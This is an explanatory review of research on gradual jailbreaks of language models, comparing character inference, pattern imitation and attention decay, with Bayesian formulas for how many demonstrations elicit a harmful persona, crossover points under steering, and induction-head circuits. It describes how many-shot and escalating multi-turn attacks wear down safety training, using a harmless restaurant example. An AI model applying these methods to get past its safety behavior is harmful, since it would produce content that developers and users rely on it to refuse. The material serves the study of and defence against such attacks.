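# Character inference, pattern imitation and attention decay as explanations of gradual jailbreaks

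## Gradual jailbreaks and three explanations of them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are single short prompts, but a gradual jailbreak makes the model lose its safety behavior little by little over a long context. The context is all the text a model takes as input when it writes its next reply, including the conversation so far. At the start of 2023, a context could hold about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a long essay. A year later, some models accepted a million or more, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a research summary from the AI company Anthropic.

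Gradual jailbreaks come in two forms. The first, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the context with demonstrations, or shots, which are example exchanges in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant complies. The attacker supplies both sides of each exchange, so the model under attack wrote none of these replies. The attacker's actual request comes last. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) described the technique with hundreds of demonstrations.

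For a harmless example with the same structure, suppose a travel company trains its assistant never to recommend specific restaurants. A many-shot prompt meant to break that rule would contain two hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant names its favorite noodle bar, pizzeria or tea room, followed by one real question about where to eat in Lyon tonight.

In multi-turn escalation, a conversation moves from harmless requests to a harmful one by small steps. Here the model writes its own replies, and the user builds on them. With the travel assistant, a user might ask what people eat in Lyon, then which districts have the most traditional restaurants, then the names of some of those restaurants, and finally which one on the list suits a first visit. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) named one version Crescendo and compared it to the foot-in-the-door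 effect in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's effect by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. Anil and colleagues also measure the probability the model assigns to a given harmful reply, which shows a change long before the model produces such a reply.

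### How a model turns context into a reply

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, including its refusals.

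In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights (its billions of internal numbers) until it predicts a vast collection of human text well. The resulting base model can continue a novel, a news report or a quarrel on a web forum, so it can produce the words of many kinds of speaker. In post-training, developers train the model on sample conversations and then reward replies that people, or other models, rate highly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests. It changes the weights, which then stay the same throughout a jailbreak while only the context changes.

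Chat models also receive text with markers that divide it into roles, usually system, user and assistant (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*). Developers set the model's behavior with instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, and post-training teaches the model to treat these instructions as authoritative. A refusal can therefore come from the weights or the system prompt, and explaining why refusals stop requires identifying which of them no longer produces refusals.

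In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its context, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given pairs of English words and their French translations, followed by another English word, will supply the French. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers also use the term more broadly, to mean that tokens late in a long text are easier to predict than tokens near its start. A many-shot jailbreak resembles the translation case, except that its examples show compliance with harmful requests, and Anil and colleagues hypothesize that much the same mechanism is involved. That hypothesis doesn't settle the main dispute, because in-context learning itself needs explaining.

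Most current models are transformers, networks that move information between tokens by attention. Each layer contains many attention heads. Before the model produces a token, each head gives every token in the context a weight between zero and one, and passes on a weighted sum of the information stored at those tokens. The weights sum to one, so one stretch of text can gain attention only if another loses it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, use π(t) for the total weight on the system prompt when the context is t tokens long. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a context of 10,000. Heads can spread attention unevenly, so π(t) has to be measured.

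Activations are the numbers that the network computes between input and output. At each layer, every token has its own list of them, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3-8B, a widely studied small model. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and some properties of text correspond to directions in this space. Researchers commonly find such a direction by taking the average activations over texts that have the property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. They can then detect the property in new text by measuring how far its activations lie along the direction. They can also add a multiple of the direction while the model runs, a method called steering, and see whether behavior changes. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) use a similar detection method in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*.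 They train a classifier on activations from harmful and benign exchanges, then apply it to the last reply of an escalating conversation, varying how much of the earlier conversation is included.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence has come in, which statisticians call the posterior. With two rival hypotheses the rule is simplest in odds:

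posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Let the first be "this assistant complies with everything" and the second "this assistant refuses harmful requests". Start at odds of 1 to 1,000, and let each demonstration be twice as probable under the first:

after 5 demonstrations: 1/1,000 × 2⁵ = 0.032, a probability of about 3%

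after 15 demonstrations: 1/1,000 × 2¹⁵ ≈ 33, a probability of about 97%

The odds become even after ten demonstrations. Each demonstration doubles the odds, but the probability barely moves at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition: log posterior odds equal log prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. The constant doubling assumes that each demonstration adds as much new evidence as the first. If later ones add less, the probability takes longer to climb.

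### The three explanations

According to character inference, the model treats the context as evidence about which character is speaking and acts as the most likely one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) states this explanation most fully. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over characters, post-training shifts that distribution toward a certain kind of assistant, and the conversation shifts it again. On this account, a many-shot jailbreak supplies "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". Escalation fits too, since each slightly bolder reply is further evidence of how this assistant behaves. Shanahan and colleagues had earlier compared a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never settles on an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the ones before. They took no position on whether the model explicitly represents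 its possible characters. The strong form of character inference needs something like such a representation, because otherwise "character" is only an observer's way of summarizing the behavior.

Pattern imitation is the explanation that the model continues the form or behavior shown in the context without representing a character. Induction heads, a circuit studied by Olsson and colleagues, illustrate this. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely, so A B … A is continued with B. Olsson and colleagues propose that larger models also have a "fuzzy" version, which matches things that are similar rather than identical. If A is a harmful request and B is a compliant answer, a run of demonstrations makes compliance the natural continuation. A newer variant treats in-context learning as a temporary equivalent of fine-tuning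 (further training on a small set of examples). *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) adopts this view, in which harmful demonstrations shift the model's internal representations step by step, much as training on them would.

Attention decay is the fall in π(t), the share of attention that goes to the system prompt, as a conversation grows. In this explanation of jailbreaks, the instructions at the start keep the model's behavior safe, but they contribute less to each new token as π(t) shrinks, until the recent text determines the reply. Li and colleagues propose attention decay to explain instruction drift, a measured decline in how well a model follows its system prompt during a conversation. They add that a chatbot becomes easier to jailbreak when it drifts from a system prompt containing safety rules. An obvious objection is that safety training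 is stored in the weights, which do not change as the conversation gets longer. A defender could answer that the trained habit of refusing depends on cues near the start of the context, which also lose attention.

*SoK* (2026), a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks, names a broader explanation than attention decay, the accumulation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a longer conversation history weakens safety behavior regardless of how its content is organized. Attention decay could explain this effect, but so could a general weakness in handling long inputs.

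### Where the predictions differ

All three explanations predict that more harmful demonstrations produce more compliance, so observing that increase alone is not enough to distinguish them. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes what fills the context, or what comes before and after it.

| Change | Character inference | Pattern imitation | Attention decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic demonstrations (compliance with harmful requests on other subjects) | Strong effect, above all if the subjects vary | Weaker effect the less they resemble the final request | Same effect as any text of equal length |
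| Harmless demonstrations (ordinary questions and answers) | Little effect, since a safe assistant would answer too | Some effect, since every request gets an answer | Same effect as any text of equal length |
| Meaningless filler | Little effect | Little effect, unless it has the form of requests and replies | Same effect as any text of equal length |
| Demonstrations in a different order | No effect | Larger effect from the latest ones, if copying favors recent text | No effect |
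| No system prompt | Different starting odds, but compliance still builds up | Compliance still builds up | No gradual loss, since there is no prompt to lose attention |
| Return to ordinary conversation | Little recovery, since ordinary replies fit both characters | Recovery, as newer exchanges supply another pattern | No recovery, and further loss as the conversation grows |

These are the predictions of each explanation in its pure form, and some are firmer than others. Character inference's prediction about harmless demonstrations is shaky. A cautious assistant occasionally refuses an innocent question, so each answer is very slight evidence for an assistant that never refuses. Even at a likelihood ratio of 1.01 per exchange, five hundred exchanges would multiply the odds by about 145. An effect from harmless demonstrations would therefore not refute character inference by itself, but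 one as large as the effect of harmful demonstrations would be much harder to reconcile with it.

In the table, character inference predicts that order has no effect, because likelihood ratios give the same product in any order. This holds for demonstrations the attacker has written in advance. In a live conversation, however, the replies depend on what came earlier, and a user who opens with the harmful request will probably get a refusal, which is evidence for the refusing character. Character inference therefore does predict that requests in a live conversation must escalate gradually, for a reason unrelated to recency.

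Experiments on these questions have to hold length constant. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built contexts of up to 128,000 tokens from harmful exchanges on mixed subjects, harmful exchanges on a single subject, harmless exchanges, an equal mix of harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary prose, or meaningless text written as prose or as questions and answers. For multi-turn attacks, *SoK* compares an escalating conversation with one of similar length that never moves toward the harmful request, and with one that goes through the same levels of malice in a scrambled order.

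The three explanations can also be true together. Bayes' rule describes how behavior should change with evidence but doesn't specify a mechanism, so a network could use circuits that copy patterns to carry out something close to inference over characters. Attention to the system prompt could determine how much it counts as evidence relative to the text that follows. Russinovich and colleagues already combine two of the ideas when they informally explain Crescendo by a model's tendency to follow patterns and to attend to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. How much each process contributes is still unknown, and the answer may differ between many-shot jailbreaking and multi-turn escalation, or between models.

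## How context could change the model's estimate of who is speaking

Character inference draws on the earlier ideas that a language model can produce many different characters and that learning from examples in the context works like Bayesian inference.

### One model, many characters

Proponents of the simulator view compare a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how matter moves without being a planet or a person, and the model determines how text continues without being any of the characters in it. A model continuing a novel may have to write lines for both a liar and the person being lied to, without sharing the aims of either. Shanahan and colleagues, who credit the idea to the online writer Janus, call the characters simulacra and define the simulator as the base model together with the software that draws tokens from it.

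Developers can turn a base model into a chatbot by starting the context with a short script that describes an assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever someone who fits the description would say. But the description is brief, and the conversation that follows adds to it or overwrites it, so a user can lead the chatbot, deliberately or by accident, into a role its designers never intended. In a many-shot jailbreak, a few lines describing a careful assistant are followed by hundreds of exchanges in which the assistant is reckless, so a reckless reply becomes the most plausible continuation.

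The model does not settle on a single character in advance, and Shanahan and colleagues offer a way to check this using a game of twenty questions. Suppose the guesser gives up, the chatbot names its object, and the guesser then regenerates that answer. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name it again, but the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. If characters work the same way, two replies sampled from the same ambiguous context could come from an assistant that refuses and an assistant that complies. A rising compliance rate would then mean that a growing share of replies comes from the complying assistant.

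Their analysis covers base models, but jailbreaks concern models that have had safety training. *The Persona Selection Model* covers these models by treating post-training as evidence too. Training on a reply raises the probability of versions of the assistant that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. The resulting distribution is the prior for each new conversation. On this account, safety training gives nearly all the probability to versions that refuse harmful requests, but a long context can reverse that if a version that complies keeps even a small probability.

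Character inference can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact. Compliance can be explained by context that favored a complying character, and refusal by evidence that was too weak. *The Persona Selection Model* discusses a hard case, in which researchers used optimization to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, even though such strings are little evidence that an assistant is compliant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggest that the strings act like a bug, distorting the model's portrayal of the assistant so that the reply opens with agreement and the rest follows in character. If they are right, a model can start to comply without any change in its estimate of who is speaking. To test character inference, researchers need numbers for the starting odds and for how much each piece of context shifts them.

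### Examples as evidence about a hidden concept

Research on in-context learning offers a way to get those numbers. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Their paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, starts from the fact that documents are coherent. An encyclopedia biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the first sentences what kind of document it is continuing. They call this hidden property a concept.

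Suppose the context contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, gives the highest probability to "Polish". In the Bayesian account, the examples make the biography concept more probable, and that concept predicts a nationality after a name. With a sum in place of the paper's integral, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

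where the sum runs over all concepts. Each concept makes its own prediction, and its posterior determines how much that prediction counts. As examples accumulate, the concept they share takes over the sum.

A list of examples, however, is an unusual document. Real biographies rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can still succeed if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the error from these odd transitions. They measure that information with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log likelihood ratio between two distributions when the text comes from the first. If the condition holds against every rival concept, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's predictions approach the best possible ones. If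 some concepts are too similar to separate, longer examples still reduce the error. A many-shot jailbreak is equally odd, since few real transcripts contain hundreds of unrelated harmful requests with a compliant answer to each, but the proof gives a reason why this need not protect a model.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept. The networks learned from examples in the context, and were more accurate when the examples were longer or more numerous. Tests with altered data showed that this ability depended on the hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned this way. Standard LSTMs have no attention heads and therefore no induction heads, so in-context learning can occur without that copying circuit, at least in this artificial setting.

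The order of the examples also affected the networks' accuracy. Bayes' rule in its simplest form predicts no order effect because it assumes the examples are independent. But a model trained on continuous documents treats a prompt as one document whose parts depend on each other, so an order effect in a real chatbot is weaker evidence against inference than it first appears.

The concepts in this theory are tasks or types of document, and applying it to jailbreaks takes a further step. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) takes that step and gives the posterior for a concept θ after k demonstrations:

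P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × P(reply₁ | request₁, θ) × … × P(replyₖ | requestₖ, θ)

The formula counts only the replies as evidence, although a long run of harmful requests could also suggest what kind of transcript the model is continuing. The proof uses only Bayes' theorem and the assumption that examples are independent once the concept is fixed, so it shows how an ideal reasoner would update. The paper presents the formula as a theorem about what a language model implicitly computes, but experiments are needed to test whether a trained network updates this way. Xie and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the model has learned the distribution of its pretraining text exactly.

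### Why a long prompt can bring out an unlikely behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning directly to safety training. They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊

Here w, which the paper writes as α, is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Such a split is always possible. A model's training text comes from many sources, and one can sort them into two groups according to how they behave. A prompt then changes the weights:

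odds of P₋ after the prompt = w/(1 − w) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. A prompt that is much more probable as ill-behaved text than as well-behaved text shifts the model toward P₋.

The main theorem needs three assumptions. First, w is greater than zero. Second, P₋ produces bad behavior on average. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a given behavior, and require the average score of P₋ to stay at or below a fixed negative number after every possible prompt. Third, the components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must raise the log likelihood ratio of P₋ to P₊ by more than β on average, no matter how much text has preceded it.

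Given these assumptions, an attacker can draw sentences from P₋ and use them as the prompt. Each one adds at least β, on average, to the log-odds of the ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score to within ε of the negative limit, or below it. For example, let w be about two in a billion, so that log 1/w = 20, and let β = 10 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 ≈ 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If safety training made the behavior a thousand times less likely, the result would rise only to about 3.1, or four sentences. These values of w and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for models in the Llama family, from Meta.

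The claim that a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior with nonzero weight comes from this result. It depends on all three assumptions, and the third is hard to satisfy. If the two components grow more alike as the bad text continues, each additional sentence provides less evidence and the attacker needs a longer prompt. An attacker also can't draw text from P₋ directly, since nobody knows how to extract it from a real model. Every real context has a maximum length, so a developer could in principle make w small enough that no prompt within that length would work.

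Two further theorems, which need stronger assumptions, cover system prompts and conversations. A system prompt with well-behaved text is evidence for P₊, and the prompt length that guarantees misbehavior grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Unlike with attention decay, the system prompt in the mixture counts just as much at the end of a long context as at the beginning. It fails only because stronger evidence against P₊ has built up.

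In a conversation, the model's own replies are also evidence about who is speaking. The early replies probably come from the well-behaved component, and each refusal adds evidence for it. Wolf and colleagues therefore find that a user needs more text in total to guarantee misbehavior through conversation than through one prompt. This fits the idea that escalating by small steps helps an attacker by avoiding refusals, although their theorem doesn't describe that kind of escalation.

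To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, a model with safety training. As a stand-in for P₋, they trained a copy of the model to show the opposite of agreeableness. When they gave the original model longer and longer prompts written by the copy, the original's distribution over replies moved toward the copy's. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the original model's behavior should change after about three sentences, which was close to where it actually changed. A system prompt encouraging good behavior delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment supports the predicted dynamics, but it used a second model in place of the hidden component.

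Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the version of the model without safety training. They conjecture that safety training might make a bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior, so fewer sentences would be needed to elicit it. This resembles the Waluigi argument that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to elicit.

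The mathematics does not require P₋ to be a character. P₋ could combine many characters with spam, arguments and badly written fiction. Wolf and colleagues mention personas as an intuition behind the mixture, and describe its two components as one way of modeling personas that is simple enough to analyze.

### The belief model and its crossover point

Wolf's theorem gives a length at which some prompt is certain to work. To predict how a model behaves before and after the change, Bigelow and colleagues derive a formula for the whole curve. They start with a target concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. The probability of c after a context x depends on the posterior odds, o(c | x):

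p(c | x) = σ(log o(c | x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. Log-odds of −4 give about 0.02, log-odds of 0 give 0.5, and log-odds of 4 give about 0.98.

Bigelow and colleagues use the log form of Bayes' rule and write the log prior odds as a constant b, which is negative for any persona that the model rarely shows by default. For the likelihood ratio, they assume that a concept's log-likelihood falls by a fixed amount each time an example contradicts it. In their experiments, every example answer fits c and contradicts c′, so only the log-likelihood of c′ falls. The evidence for c should then grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

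Real models learn more slowly than that. Earlier studies, including the one on many-shot jailbreaking by Anil and colleagues, found that the benefit of further examples falls off as a power law. Bigelow and colleagues build this into their model by letting the nth example contribute A/n^α, where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. The total after N examples is approximately

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

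with γ standing for A/(1 − α).

The last term comes from steering. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations and that the log-odds rise linearly along it. Adding m times the direction to the activations therefore shifts the log-odds by a·m, where a is a constant. Because the shift is the same for every context, they interpret it as a change in the prior. The full model is

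log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona becomes more likely than its complement when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the persona is the more likely one from the start and the formula doesn't apply.

As an example, take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The evidence from N examples is then simply √N.

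| Examples (N) | Evidence (√N) | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with a steering shift of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Without steering, the crossover occurs at 36 examples. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would measure a probability of 0.12 and might conclude that the model resists the persona fairly well, but at 64 examples the probability would be 0.88. A steering shift of +2 lowers the crossover to 16 examples, and a shift of −2 raises it to 64.

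The starting odds matter more here than in Wolf's theorem. If safety training doubled b from −6 to −12, the crossover would move from 36 examples to 144. In the theorem, doubling log 1/w at most doubles the length of the prompt. The difference arises because the discount α makes later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. But for any α below 1 the total evidence grows without limit, so the crossover always exists, even if it lies beyond the maximum context length.

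The discount is also the least Bayesian part of the model. Bigelow and colleagues define it by comparing the power law with an ideal Bayesian learner that has their likelihood function and accumulates evidence at a constant rate. They added the discount to fit the measured curves. The formula therefore describes a learner that follows Bayes' rule, except that it increasingly undercounts evidence as more arrives.

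### Tests of the belief model

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The dataset for each persona has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The context held between 0 and 128 of these questions, each with the answer the persona would give, and ended with a new question. The researchers measured the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", so they didn't need to judge written replies.

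The main experiments used an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. For each number of examples, the researchers drew 100 random sets of examples and averaged the results. They repeated this at different steering strengths, which gave 725 averages per persona, and fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to them. To check the fit, they left out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and used the rest to predict the missing results. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

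Other models gave similar results:

| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The larger Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for probabilities, and it took on the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that models show more readily by default, such as an interest in science.

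These correlations are strong, but the test was narrow. The data used to fit the model covered every persona and every number of examples, so the model had to predict results only for new steering strengths, which mostly lay between those already in the data. A high correlation is also easier to reach when many of the values are near 0 or 1, as they are at the two ends of an S-shaped curve. A harder test would fit the constants on short contexts and predict the crossover in long ones, which a developer would need to do to anticipate a many-shot jailbreak.

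At large steering strengths, the models' answers drifted toward an even split between yes and no, even after many examples, so the linear assumption holds only within a certain range. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues say this could mean that the model represents beliefs nonlinearly, that their method of finding directions failed, or that the model doesn't represent the concept.

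### Whether the curve shows a character

The persona datasets rule out the simplest form of pattern imitation, in which a model repeats the most common answer. Half of the persona's answers are "yes" and half are "no", so this would match the persona only half the time. To do better, the model has to respond to what each statement means.

Explanations that don't involve a character remain possible. A model could learn a rule to agree with callous statements and disagree with kind ones without representing anyone who holds those views. It could also find the earlier statements most similar to the new one and favor the answers that followed them, as the fuzzy induction heads proposed by Olsson and colleagues might do. More examples would provide more and closer matches, making the persona's answers more likely.

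Such a process could produce the same S-shaped curve. When a language model chooses between "yes" and "no", it computes a score for each, and the relative probability of "yes" is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. Anything that steadily raises this difference, whether inference or copying, makes the probability climb slowly, then quickly, then level off. Steering also changes the scores, and if its effect adds to that of the examples, the curve shifts in the way Bigelow and colleagues observed. The additive effect suggests that steering and examples influence the same quantity, but that quantity need not be a belief about who is speaking.

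An experiment by Bigelow and colleagues supports this caution. They gave the language model sentences from financial news with the sentiment labels (positive, neutral or negative) swapped around, so it had to learn a new meaning for each label. This task involves a labeling rule but no persona. The belief model fitted the results almost as well as before, with a correlation of 0.96, although the language model needed many more examples to learn the rule. The result fits their theory, which concerns beliefs about "latent concepts", a term that covers both personas and labeling rules. But because the same curve appears with and without a persona, the curve alone can't show that a model has inferred a character.

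Their averages don't show whether behavior changes gradually or suddenly within a single context. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes two ways a model might use its hypotheses. In model averaging, every hypothesis contributes to the prediction in proportion to its probability. In model selection, only the most probable hypothesis counts, so behavior switches abruptly when a different one becomes the most probable. An average probability of 0.5 over 100 contexts could mean 0.5 in each, or near 0 in fifty and near 1 in the other fifty. The belief model fits these averages better than it fits individual results, so its smooth curve may conceal sudden switches that happen at different points in different contexts. An attacker would see the difference, because they work with one context at a time.

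The model also allows only two hypotheses, the target persona and everything else, but a real jailbreak involves more. Demonstrations of compliance with lock-picking requests fit an assistant that complies with everything as well as they fit one that is lax only about locks. These two assistants would respond differently to a request about poisons. Character inference has to distinguish them to predict how far a jailbreak spreads, but a model with a single target concept can't. Bigelow and colleagues name the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation.

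Finally, the experiments measured agreement with statements, and none of the examples showed an assistant carrying out a harmful request. Three of the personas come from earlier research on many-shot jailbreaking, and the curves look similar, but safety training may suppress harmful acts more strongly than agreement with an unpleasant statement. The new question also came from the same dataset as the examples. If a model had inferred a callous speaker, its advice, tone and willingness to refuse should also change, whereas a rule for answering these questions would have little effect elsewhere. Yes/no answers don't show whether those other behaviors changed.

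## How models copy patterns from examples in the context

Pattern imitation needs a mechanism that can copy from the context, and transformers contain several circuits that do so.

### Induction heads

The best-known copying circuit is the induction head, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found in very small transformers. Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example from Olsson and colleagues. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict the next word:

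1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token a record of the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head starts from the last token, the second "cat". It searches the context for a token that carries the record "cat came before me" and puts most of its attention on "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the last position, which makes "sat" a more likely next word.

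Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on", then "the", then "mat". The second step uses the output of the first, so the circuit needs at least two layers. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice in a row and looking for heads that help to predict the second copy, where knowledge of English is of no use.

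Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability. The researchers did not run that test on their largest models, so the evidence for those models was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

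### Copying something more abstract than words

In a many-shot jailbreak, the model has to copy a more general pattern than the literal text of the examples, such as an answer following each request. Literal copying can't explain the jailbreak because the last request is new and its answer appears nowhere in the context.

Some induction heads copy at a more abstract level. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues studied one head using a list of two-word phrases, each followed by a number for its type. "January bird" and "April fish" each combine a month and an animal, so they get the same number, while "grey bird" gets a different one. When the model had to supply the number after "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", although "grey bird" shares a word with the phrase. On similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions.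 Another head matched words with their translations in English, French and German. Both heads also copied random tokens, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. The search in step 2 can probably compare meanings or categories that earlier layers have computed, which would explain the abstract matching, but the researchers could not trace this circuit in a model that large.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later found that some heads specialize in copying token by token and others in copying the meaning of a whole word. With 32 of the token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was prompted to repeat. Llama-3-8B, also with token-copying heads disabled, was given a Python loop and wrote shorter code that did the same thing. Disabling the meaning-copying heads hurt translation and synonym matching but left verbatim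 copying intact.

Learning a task from examples seems to depend on another kind of head, which produces function vectors. A function vector is a compact internal summary of a task, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model perform the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models ten examples of a task and disabled one type of head at a time. Disabling function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random, as long as the strongest function vector heads stayed active.

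Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion, but they measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads usually mattered more than function vector heads. Induction heads are essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were disabled. The two types of head are also related, since Yin and Steinhardt saw some induction heads become function vector heads during training, though never the reverse. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" that handle abstract patterns and whose output resembles function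 vectors.

These findings make imitation look more like inference. If function vector heads drive many-shot jailbreaking, the model condenses the demonstrations into something like "the task here is to answer every request". That summary is more like the hidden concept in the Bayesian account than like copied text, though it need not represent a character. But the experiments used harmless tasks, so they don't show which heads matter when the demonstrations compete with safety training.

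### Late layers that copy false examples

In a jailbreak, the context conflicts with something the model already does well by default. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied a harmless version of this conflict by giving models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with the labels consistently swapped. Accuracy on new items fell as the number of false examples rose. On tasks with more than two labels, the models increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples taught, so they were copying the error rather than just getting confused.

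The researchers then decoded an answer from each layer by applying the model's final decoding step to that layer's activations. Accuracy was similar with true and false examples up to a certain layer, after which it kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this split usually came between layers 13 and 14. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with false examples from 37% to 48%, and lowered it only from 66% to 64% with true ones. Switching off just the attention heads in those layers worked equally well. The same split appeared in models trained to follow instructions. However, switching off the late attention heads did not help in GPT-NeoX, a larger model.

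Halawi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "false induction heads". In one toy task, the examples labeled vegetables as "sport". When the model reached the word "beet", these heads attended to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic" and made "sport" more likely. Disabling five of them in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, reduced the gap between the model's accuracy after true examples and after false ones by 38.9% on average across 14 datasets. Disabling five random heads had little effect. The researchers picked the five heads using only the toy task, so the same heads copy errors in many tasks.

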